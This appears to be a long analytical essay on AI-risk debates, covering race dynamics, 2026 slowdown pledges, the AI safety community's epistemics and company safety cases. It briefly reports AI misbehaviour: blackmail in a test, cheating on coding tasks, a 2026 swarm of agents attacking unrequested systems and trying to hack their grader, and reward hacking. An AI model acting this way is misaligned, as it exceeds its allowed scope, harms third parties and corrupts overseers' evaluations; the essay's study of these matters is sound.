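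The founders may have held their views before they started the firm. All three worked at Epoch AI, a research organization that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu published a review of the arguments that AI automation could cause explosive economic growth. The blogger thezvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, disagreed strongly with the founders but concluded from a long interview that their beliefs made founding the company "highly overdetermined". The founders thought human-level AI was fairly far off and expected the problems it would bring to be easy to solve. This looks like a selection effect, since people who expect and welcome automation are the ones likely to start a company that sells it.

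The earlier work doesn't show that they also thought nobody could refuse automation. The essay making that claim appeared some months after the company launched, and the claim helps most with recruitment. A similar statement from 2023 would count against motivated reasoning. Without one, the timing fits both an honest belief and a convenient one.

The founders' case for joining them doesn't really depend on automation being inevitable. They also argue that automation is desirable because it would bring cures for disease and enormous wealth. If they are right, engineers have a reason to help even if governments could stop it. But inevitability is no reason to bring automation forward if it is harmful. The claim of inevitability is most useful for persuading people who aren't sure whether automation is good. This fits Drago's suspicion, although honest people often give more reasons than they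 need.

### The charge that doom can't be tested

In November 2025 the same three founders replied to people who had accused them of helping to destroy the world. Barnett and colleagues complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument to answer, so they chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one. They mainly objected that the book relies on parables and makes no predictions about existing AI that could turn out false.

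Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of AI misbehaviour as signs of alien drives, including blackmail in a test and cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues replied that people do these things too, so the list fits human drives better. They agreed that an AI that seems friendly might be hiding hostile aims, but argued that nobody should believe this without specific evidence, just as nobody should assume that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. They expected AI to spend a long time with about as much power as a large company has now, able to resist control in some circumstances but unable to take over the world, and thought developers could find and fix faults during that period.

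Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum gave several answers to the essay. One said that some dangerous behaviour will appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce it earlier, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another thought it hardly mattered whether AI's drives were alien, because no one's preferences match everyone else's and so even a single human with overwhelming power would be dangerous. This is a good answer to the point about human drives, though it changes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. A reader who sided with the founders denied that MIRI deserved credit for predicting AI systems that cheat to earn rewards. In a 1998 experiment, researchers had already rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles.

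Two readers tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. Someone who expects AI to bring either extinction or unlimited wealth has no use for money won afterwards, so they discussed having the sceptic pay $1,000 immediately. The sceptic would receive twice as much at the end of 2034, adjusted for the growth of share prices, if the world was still fairly normal. They hadn't agreed on terms, partly because the sceptic saw a 25% chance that the other person wouldn't pay. But a bet like this commits both people in advance to what would prove them wrong.

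The founders didn't hold their own forecast to the standard they set for Yudkowsky and Soares. They asked the two writers for evidence from existing AI systems, yet their own case for inevitability relied on Aztec street grids and the similar eyes of humans and octopuses. Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about AI, also scrutinized opposing views more closely than his own.

Events have also weakened their claim that harmful behaviour is rare. Amodei describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. People cheat in exams too, so the incident doesn't settle whether AI's drives are alien, but it does show that AI with recognisably human faults can be dangerous.

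### How expecting a race can start one

The claim that AI's future is already decided could do the most damage if the people able to slow AI down believe it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that merely talking about an AI race might encourage developers to cut corners on safety. A game with two companies and invented payoffs shows how this could happen. Each company decides whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do.

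| A company's choice | Its payoff if the other restrains | Its payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Both companies do best if both restrain, because a safe technology is worth more to them than a risky lead. Holding back alone is the worst result. Let p be the probability a company gives to the other restraining. Its expected payoffs are then:

restraint: 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

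racing: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Restraint is better when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, that is, when p, the probability each company assigns to the other holding back, is above one half. If each thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so both hold back and get 4. If a widely read essay convinces both that the race is unstoppable, and p falls to 40%, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so both race and get 1. Each then sees the other racing, which seems to prove the essay right. Both companies reasoned correctly from what they expected, and neither wanted this result.

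The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would dominate the whole market. Racing is then worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always one more than restraint. Both companies race whatever they expect the other to do, although both would prefer 4 each to 1 each. Neither an essay about inevitability nor promises of restraint can change their choice.

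In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that leading AI developers increasingly wanted to slow down but that none could risk doing so alone. That is true in both games, so it doesn't show that the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. The games differ in what a company would do if it were certain that everyone else would hold back. That depends partly on how dangerous the company thinks AI is. If the winners of the race might be killed by their own AI, winning is worth less, and a prisoner's dilemma can turn into the first game. Shah's view that each developer does best by being cautious if the others are also describes the first game.

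Adding more companies makes restraint harder. Suppose a company has five rivals, and it takes only one of them racing to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. If each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 59%. If each is 85% likely, the chance falls to 44%, which is below the threshold. A group can therefore end up racing even when its members have a lot of trust in each other.

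### Promises and delays in 2026

Events in 2026 give some idea of which game AI companies are playing. In February Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Version 3.0 made pausing conditional on a significant lead over competitors. This is sensible for a company that expects its rivals to race, because it loses little by pausing when it is well ahead. But if several companies adopted the same policy while none had a significant lead, none would pause, even if they all wanted to.

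The AI employees' letter to the US government, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July. Its 1,171 signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the letter helps create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else sees the possible need for coordination. Such common knowledge can raise p in the first game. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, so Anthropic's staff could see that a senior person at their main rival shared their concern.

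By August the AI race seemed to have paused. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the pause to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. A few quiet weeks can have many causes, so they are weak evidence of restraint.

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, because the other two need cooperation. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the call.

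Endorsements alone are weak evidence of what a company will do. In both games, a company that plans to race still does better if its rival holds back, so it has good reason to praise restraint. OpenAI went beyond praise by matching Anthropic's pledge on evaluators. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found that neither company had given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. President Trump also refused to slow American AI, which made it less likely that a law would soon require companies to keep their promises.

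According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), Pachocki proposed in November a way for companies to check each other's progress. They would agree not to push their models below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor them well enough. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score means a more capable model. He admitted that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. He didn't name a first limit, and no company has signed a binding agreement.

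The clearest act of restraint came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training a more advanced model before using it to improve the next generation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that a few hours after the announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence.

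Anthropic accepted this delay without a binding agreement, which counts against the idea that no company can ever slow down alone. OpenAI and Google released new models that same month, though they must have trained them earlier. Anthropic also gave up fairly little by delaying. Smaller research projects continued, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei called the measures experiments and made no permanent commitment to them. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before the announcement, so it could afford to wait. None of this refutes Mechanize's founders, who accept that delays can happen and deny only that people can refuse the technology for good.

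Amodei accepts part of the inevitability claim. In an earlier essay he called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", as Quartz reported. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone joined. The answer would show whether he merely doubts that others would stop or would want to continue even if they did.

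A law could help in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a regulator imposed a 2-point penalty on any company that raced, racing would be worth 4p − 1, and restraint would always be better. This is roughly why Amodei wants mandatory rules. For example, he would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. But rules for everyone would also spare Anthropic from being the only company to slow down, so his support for them doesn't go against his own interest.

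An American law wouldn't bind China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American work. If American companies kept new models to themselves for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. So in the first game, holding back alone may be worth more than 0. If it were worth 0.5, a company would need only a one-in-three chance that the other would hold back. People who overestimate how much they would lose by holding back alone will therefore race when they don't need to.

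### Whether the warnings made things worse

People who warn about AI may have encouraged the race they wanted to prevent. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long been sceptical of language models, blames those who said that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people) was about to arrive. He argues that they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the country's survival. He thinks this may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, reacted so aggressively when Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

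If Marcus is right, the warnings were partly self-fulfilling. But AI companies also had products that people wanted, and sales of those products would probably have attracted investors even without the warnings. Drago traces the investment boom to the release of ChatGPT, which most people at OpenAI hadn't expected to succeed. Marcus's argument is stronger for governments, which may have responded less to sales than to claims that AI would decide the balance of power. To separate the two causes, researchers could compare how private investment and government spending changed after prominent warnings and after successful product releases.

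It is hard to warn about AI without also advertising it. One day in 2026, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell after Amodei published his second essay on slowing down. Mynavi News attributes the fall to a passage in which he said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Investors apparently took a call for caution as evidence that AI was getting better at writing software. This is only one example, and share prices move for many reasons.

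Marcus also thinks the warnings were wrong because language models were nowhere near as capable as the pessimists claimed. That part of his case has held up poorly. In a draft from the summer of 2025, he listed the models' failures at counting letters, comparing decimals and following the rules of chess, and called it laughable that anyone expected all such problems to be solved within three years. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. However, accurate warnings could speed up a race even more than exaggerated ones, since competitors would learn from them that the prize was real.

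The warnings may have had less influence in either direction than both sides assume. Campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, but Amodei says it made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He says he changed his mind because of AI's faster progress since the summer of 2026 and the attack by OpenAI's agents that year.

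## How the AI safety community forms and keeps its beliefs

Few people can judge all the evidence on AI risk themselves. Most rely partly on colleagues, forums and researchers they trust, so their beliefs depend on how those people came to agree. The AI safety community has grown since the early 2000s and overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

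### Jobs, forecasts, papers and prizes

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They started in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, which spent heavily on AI safety with money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried until his company went bankrupt that year. They then examined how the community recruits members and produces what it regards as knowledge. They aimed to describe these practices, so their study can't show how much each one changes people's minds.

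In a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Ahmed argued that the community's recruitment and its research reinforce each other. She and her colleagues looked at four areas where this happens: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

The careers website 80,000 Hours recommended working on problems that were important, solvable and neglected, and told readers that AI safety was one of them. A student who follows this advice may join a university group, read the same few books as its other members and get a job at an AI company. She may then discuss her work on the forums where she first came across the ideas. People post research there without waiting for peer review, and others quickly build on it.

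Forecasting can make a shared worry look precise. The community has its own polling organizations and think tanks, which give journalists and politicians statistics about AI risk. One critic who otherwise admired the movement's forecasting complained that people put invented numbers into a simple model and present the frightening result as a forecast.

Ahmed says safety researchers struggle to point to measurable signs that they have made AI safer. They therefore have to rely on one another to judge which work is promising. Prizes can bring in outsiders, but the sponsor chooses the question and usually the judges, who may prefer answers that fit their existing views. *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, a later podcast interview, describes the result as a "spiral of reproduced urgency".

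This is a plausible account of how a belief spreads, but much of it would fit any young field. Cancer researchers also have career advisers, conferences and prizes, so having them doesn't show that a field's concern is unfounded. Ahmed herself says the community uses polls and think tanks much as other movements always have, and she found most of the people she interviewed very earnest.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* made a similar charge, and some members of the community replied in the comments that it was a few years out of date. They pointed out that recruiters now advertise on LinkedIn, that a British government institute had offered £15 million in grants partly to involve academics, and that companies, charities and universities all do safety research. One doubted that a fair comparison would show academia to be any less insular. But a commenter who runs a safety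 programme agreed that researchers hurry ahead without checking their assumptions enough.

### Five pressures towards agreement

The simplest pressure comes from recruitment, which can make a group more worried about AI risk without anyone reasoning badly or changing their mind. *Now What?*, a forum post about building the field, mentions a "pyramid scheme" argument, in which people increase their impact by recruiting two others like themselves. Suppose a group has 60 worried members and 40 unworried ones. Each worried member recruits two people who share the worry, while the unworried see no reason to recruit anybody. After one round, 82% of the group is worried, and after two rounds, 93%.

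Funding can similarly direct a lot of work towards one set of questions, even if everyone is honest. A funder who thinks AI could cause extinction has good reason to pay for work on extinction, and a researcher who needs a salary has good reason to propose it. One of Transformer's readers observed that researchers who can't support themselves have to fit their plans to what appeals to funders. Reasoning goes wrong only when people come to believe the claims in their grant applications because they need the money.

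The founding of Mechanize shows how funders might come to favour organizations whose staff agree about AI risk. When its founders left Epoch AI, a critic accused them of damaging trust in the community. The critic wanted forecasting organizations to hire people with different views, but thought this could work only if the less worried ones didn't use what they learned to speed up AI. A funder who shared this concern might prefer organizations that hire only worried people, out of fear of betrayal rather than because their forecasts are better.

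Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy is a weak test of how much the AI safety community's beliefs depend on funding, because other donors remained. The community carried on after his fund closed, so its beliefs can't have depended on him alone.

Deference to senior figures needs no bad reasoning either, unless somebody counts the resulting opinions as independent. Suppose n people make equally reliable estimates, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same error. Averaging their estimates is then worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

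n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the opinions of 20 people have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they provide about as much information as 1.9 independent opinions. Adding more people who defer in the same way hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent opinions never rises above 2.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, gives some idea of how much people in the community defer to others' views. Several thought the community was too insular or did too little independent thinking. But the experts disagreed more than the interviewer expected. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer had asked them to set aside other people's opinions, which may have brought out disagreements they would normally keep to themselves. On the other hand, everyone in the sample took the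 risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available.

Shared vocabulary can make a group look more united than it is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered the view that any research meant to reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They found that this fits poorly with how people in the field use the term, which they often reserve for catastrophes from future systems. On that narrower usage, somebody who works on wrongful arrests caused by face recognition isn't a safety researcher. If a pollster uses the narrower definition, nearly all the safety researchers polled will be worried about catastrophe, partly because of how the group was defined.

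Researchers can use a technical term without error as long as they keep its meaning fixed. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), researchers often treat alignment as a formal property that they can verify with benchmarks. A reader who takes a high score on such a benchmark as proof that a system has good values is mistakenly switching to a second meaning of "alignment".

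The last pressure is the social penalty for dissent. *The Seeker's Game*, a collection of sketches from the Bay Area, describes a man called Adrian who likes to discuss consciousness and moral philosophy. After getting strange looks at parties, he becomes more reserved and fits in better. He also feels he must disguise how he develops his ideas, because his free, associative style breaks the community's norms for good reasoning.

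Silence can be a reasonable choice, but it misleads other people. Suppose 40 of a community's 100 members have serious doubts but only 10 of them say so, while 45 of the other 60 share their views. A newcomer who treats the speakers as a fair sample will conclude that 18% of members have doubts, not 40%. Employees of AI companies may have even more to lose by speaking.

### Who looks for the counterarguments

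In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published an essay sceptical of high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He distrusted long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts, and he worried about how his community formed its beliefs. He also saw a selection effect in the arguments, because a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time finding and spreading arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable group had worked as hard on the opposing arguments. Sempere still thought the risk was important, but he didn't think anyone should be nearly certain of disaster.

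Suppose there are 60 independent and equally good arguments about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, 30 that it will and 30 that it won't. Each argument for catastrophe multiplies the odds of one by 1.2, and each argument against divides them by 1.2. Twenty people search for arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe, two search for arguments that it won't, and each person finds and publishes one.

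An honest reader starts at even odds and reads all 22 arguments. The two reassuring ones cancel two of the others, leaving 18:

odds after reading = 1 × 1.2¹⁸ ≈ 27

The reader now puts the probability of catastrophe at about 96%, while someone who could read all 60 arguments would have stayed at 50%. Neither the reader nor the searchers made an error of logic, but the reader didn't know how many people had searched on each side. With that information, they could have seen that both sides had found one argument per person, so the difference in numbers was no evidence of danger.

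Real cases are harder to correct for the number of people searching. People usually find the easiest arguments first, so 20 searchers will probably find fewer each than two would, and dividing by the number of searchers would be unfair to the larger group. Many arguments for danger also share premises, so a reader shouldn't multiply them as if they were independent. And a single argument that settled the question would outweigh all the others, however few people had looked for it.

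The imbalance may also have changed since 2023. AI companies have a lot of money and a strong interest in finding reassuring arguments, and optimists such as Pope and Belrose have published detailed ones. Some imbalance is desirable, just as a bridge inspector should spend more time looking for cracks than for evidence that the bridge is sound. But people who read only the inspector's list of cracks, or only MIRI's list of possible disasters, will probably be too worried.

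### An insider's complaint

A member of the effective altruism movement who had spent several years around its AI safety workers thought they shared a worldview in which artificial general intelligence is coming soon and is the most important fact about the future. In this personal account, people who feel the danger of AI strongly are the most likely to join the field. As they gain seniority, they set the research agenda and fund work that fits it, and newcomers pick up the same view from the people around them. The worldview also shapes their conversations and emotions, which makes it harder to see from outside.

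Much of this is selection, but the writer also described bad reasoning. Insiders tended to assume that anyone who disagreed hadn't engaged with the arguments, was engaged in motivated reasoning, was evil, or was too frightened to face the truth. People who dismiss every critic in these ways can't learn from criticism. The writer also thought that insiders treated high scores on AI tests as stronger evidence of danger than they were. A high score should cause much worry only if it reflects a real ability and that ability creates a real risk.

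The writer admitted that this description rested on general impressions, and commenters challenged it. One said that people in the wider field mostly think a catastrophe is likely enough to be worth working to prevent, and also worry about war, pandemics and inequality. The writer agreed that the description applied only to effective altruists working on AI safety. A newcomer found the description familiar but had noticed a split between people who expect extinction and people who expect serious disruption whether or not everyone dies. Another reader compared the worldview to religious beliefs about the end of the world, and thought the resemblance was a reason for caution.

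The community is also divided about what to do. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes one camp that considers superintelligence inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, and another that opposes racing towards it at all. So the pressures towards agreement have limits, at least on policy.

### The same pressures among opponents

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, face similar pressures. For example, a Mechanize employee who came to think automation should slow down would probably find few colleagues who agreed, and would have an obvious reason to keep quiet.

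Sceptics also have reasons not to change their minds. In the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, someone who had long doubted the case for AI safety work admitted to not wanting the "ego hit" of having been wrong. This is closer to motivated reasoning than most of the pressures above, although people who can name such a motive are more likely to resist it.

Other critics of the safety community study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring. In March 2023 an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Some of these critics objected that the letter drew attention away from present harms. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how such disputes push people into two camps, which it labels Ethics and Alignment.

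Political scientists use the term "ideological sorting" for when opinions on separate questions come to line up with group membership, even though logic doesn't connect them. For example, whether hiring software is biased has little bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence, so someone could easily worry about both problems or neither. Once people sort into camps, fewer hold mixed views. Each camp then loses the members the other side would have trusted, and it becomes easier to dismiss an argument because of who makes it.

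Each camp also attributes the other's beliefs to its interests or character. Some people in Ethics say that Alignment consists mostly of privileged, highly educated white men, who worry about extinction because few other harms from AI would reach them. People in Alignment complain that people in Ethics answer them with insults and dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect". People in both camps complain that they have suffered for speaking out, and Bristow and colleagues note that companies have penalized some researchers for raising concerns about present harms.

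The camps use different vocabulary. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* suggests telling groups apart by whether they talk about safety, ethics, security or economics. These differences can be hard to see from outside. Häggström (2024) recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing until shortly before he began working on safety at OpenAI. He then discovered that the two communities "despise each other".

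Bristow and colleagues present the two camps, Alignment and Ethics, as stereotypes that don't fit many real people. Both distrust AI companies, worry about competition among them and support many of the same regulations. They have different values and priorities, but one of their main disagreements is about a prediction. People in the Alignment camp think that humans will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while people in the Ethics camp think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future.

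### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested on a much larger scale whether such disputes are about predictions, facts or values. They used the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke down guests' statements about AI's risks into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third combined their answers. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement, and supplied premises that speakers had left unstated. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

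The models then compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each made up of an optimistic argument and a pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. The models looked for the root disagreements in these pairs, meaning those that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled some other point.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
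|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions made up the small remainder. Optimists and pessimists therefore talked a lot about current facts but disagreed about them much less than one would expect. For example, Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun agreed on the present state of the technology, and both considered extinction unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether having many good AI systems could make failures recoverable.

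These results make it less likely that the two sides mainly want different things or have learned different facts. They don't show whether either side is reasoning honestly, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. Their evidence comes from guests one host chose, speaking in public, and a language model may supply a premise the speaker never had in mind.

Arguments about jobs followed a similar pattern, but forecasts were even more prominent. Arguments about AI companions seemed to depend more on values and definitions, such as what counts as a genuine relationship, but there were too few of them to be sure. Koçak and colleagues worry that disputes about forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which Bristow and colleagues expect sorting to cause. More evidence would then be less likely to settle the disputes.

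### Rules for checking one another

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposed eight principles for researchers who make claims about AI safety. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their code and data, report failures as well as successes, and claim no more than their evidence supports. For any major safety claim, they would ask at least one independent team to try to break the result and would publish critiques alongside the original paper. They would also maintain their data for others to use, keep a running record of what they don't know, and appoint devil's advocates to challenge the group's assumptions.

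Some of these rules would weaken the pressure to agree. Rewarding people who find flaws makes it easier to dissent, and an independent team has less reason to defer to the researchers it is checking. Registering a hypothesis makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, as Carl did in the earlier example.

Navaie tried a simplified version of these standards on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie scored the papers alone, and the sample is so small that up to about 28% of all such papers could cite an independent check. The result for limitations is still some evidence that alignment researchers are willing to admit doubt, though other people seldom test their claims.

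The code as a whole has had only a limited trial. Scorers used its rules to audit eight published papers, and their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. People can evidently apply the rules fairly consistently, but the audit didn't test whether following them leads to better beliefs. Navaie also expects adoption to be a coordination problem, because whoever follows the code first will take on burdens that others avoid.

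Better checking wouldn't remove the imbalance that Sempere described, because twenty carefully tested arguments on one side and two on the other would still mislead a reader who didn't know how many people had searched for arguments on each side. A funder could address this more directly by paying people to look for the missing arguments, and Open Philanthropy has tried something similar. In March 2023 it launched a contest for new considerations that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and awarded prizes of up to $50,000 each, plus a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, which brings worried experts and sceptical forecasters together to debate.

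Inviting criticism this way is better than waiting for it, but the contest still relied on a funder to recognize good objections to its own views. It was also a small counterweight, because a prize pays for one essay, while many of the people who look for dangers are paid to do it full-time.

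## How AI companies judge the risk of their own systems

An AI company that tests its own system is in much the same position as a funder judging objections to its own views, but with far more money at stake. The company's staff build the system, choose the tests, interpret the results and decide whether to release it. They can set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to train or release. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe building one as an example of motivated reasoning, because developers may aim to show that their system is safe instead of finding out whether it is.

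This concern is based on psychology and isn't an accusation against any particular company. Developers can argue for one side without deceiving themselves, just as a defence lawyer can argue for acquittal while privately thinking her client guilty. They deceive themselves when they forget that they are advocates and come to believe their own case.

### Choosing the test

Barrett and colleagues examine the claim that releasing a system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. A developer can defend this claim by arguing that the system isn't capable of serious attacks. Evaluators can't test this by having the system attack a real bank, so they use proxy tasks, such as finding a flaw in a practice program. If these tasks are badly chosen or too hard, the system will fail them and look harmless, even though it could carry out other attacks. Evaluators who expect a reassuring result may choose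 such tasks without realizing it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluators can reasonably choose any three of ten tasks. A dangerous model would fail six, and a harmless one would fail all ten. If the evaluators choose at random, the dangerous model has a one-in-six chance of failing all three (6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8). Three failures are then six times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, so they are good evidence of safety. But if the evaluators' hopes lead them to three tasks that the dangerous model would fail, each of which might look sensible on its own, both models will fail all three and the result won't help tell them apart.

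Small biases also add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case. The fragment had seven parts, far fewer than a complete case, and all of them had to be right. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each part, assuming the parts were independent. If hopeful evaluators put each part at 99.3% when the correct figure was 97%, they should be only about 81% confident in the conclusion.

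One of the parts is the claim that the company's executives would take a dangerous system offline within a day. A successful drill supports this claim, but no revenue is at stake in a drill, and the same executives might hesitate in a real emergency.

As a remedy, Barrett and colleagues propose having people challenge the argument that a system is safe. The developers first look for weaknesses themselves, for instance by imagining that the argument has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't help to build the argument then challenge it, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. After each round, the developers fix what they can and record the remaining doubts, and somebody has to assess those doubts and explicitly accept the risk. The challengers will have biases too, but these should partly offset the developers' biases, much as a prosecutor's biases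 offset a defence lawyer's. Outside reviewers of one missile defence system had no strong wish to confirm that it was safe, which helped them find that it might launch by accident.

The executives who hear arguments for and against releasing an AI system usually profit from a release, unlike a judge in court, who gains nothing from either verdict. Putting doubts in writing helps because it makes warnings harder to forget. If a system later fails in a way that someone predicted, investigators with access to the record can see who dismissed the warning and why.

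### What staff stand to gain

Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies San Francisco's AI community, has interviewed researchers at leading AI companies off the record. She told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that nearly all of them struggled to say how an ordinary 17-year-old should prepare for the future. Most people she knew in the industry expected AI to displace a great many workers within a few years, and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone was not an unusual estimate. She asked the researchers why they were building AI despite these risks.

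The more common answer was that AI could end disease and make almost everything cheap, which would justify the risk. Others said that somebody would build it regardless, so they might as well help make it safer and secure a share of the profits. Some people fear that once AI does most of the work, anyone without shares in it will belong to a "permanent underclass". Sun says the phrase is partly a joke, but she has met many young workers who sought jobs at AI companies because of this fear. A friend told her that about half her cohort of Berkeley doctoral students had decided to finish early to take such jobs.

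Employees who own shares have a financial reason to believe that AI will be extremely powerful, but not that it will kill everyone, because they couldn't benefit from their shares if it did. If money were distorting their judgement, they would probably give high estimates of what AI can do and low estimates of the chance of extinction. Sun's interviews fit the first prediction better than the second, though the same people might put the chance of extinction at 20% instead of 10% if they had no shares.

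Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that senior employees at AI companies tend to be more worried about AI than junior ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Senior staff usually hold more shares, so they would be less worried if money alone shaped their views. However, some may have joined the field early because they were worried, and so have had more time to be promoted.

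Status also matters, but its effect depends on who a person's peers are. Sun says "doomer" is one of the most embarrassing things to be among start-up founders and investors. Inside the AI companies, researchers respect technical safety work, and several of the most eminent scientists in the field have given warnings themselves. Sun worries more about the independent writers and policy experts who have been leaving for AI companies, where she thinks they can no longer do credible journalism or advocacy. Their moves leave the companies with fewer outside critics, even if none of these people has changed their mind.

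The belief that a less careful company would otherwise lead may ease an employee's conscience more than any other. If it is true, building a dangerous technology may make the world safer. Staff at every leading company can believe this, but at most one company can be the most careful. Several could still be more careful than whichever company would replace them, and this more modest claim is probably a better argument for staying.

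### One who left and several who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't properly taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race. He considered both companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure to compete, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

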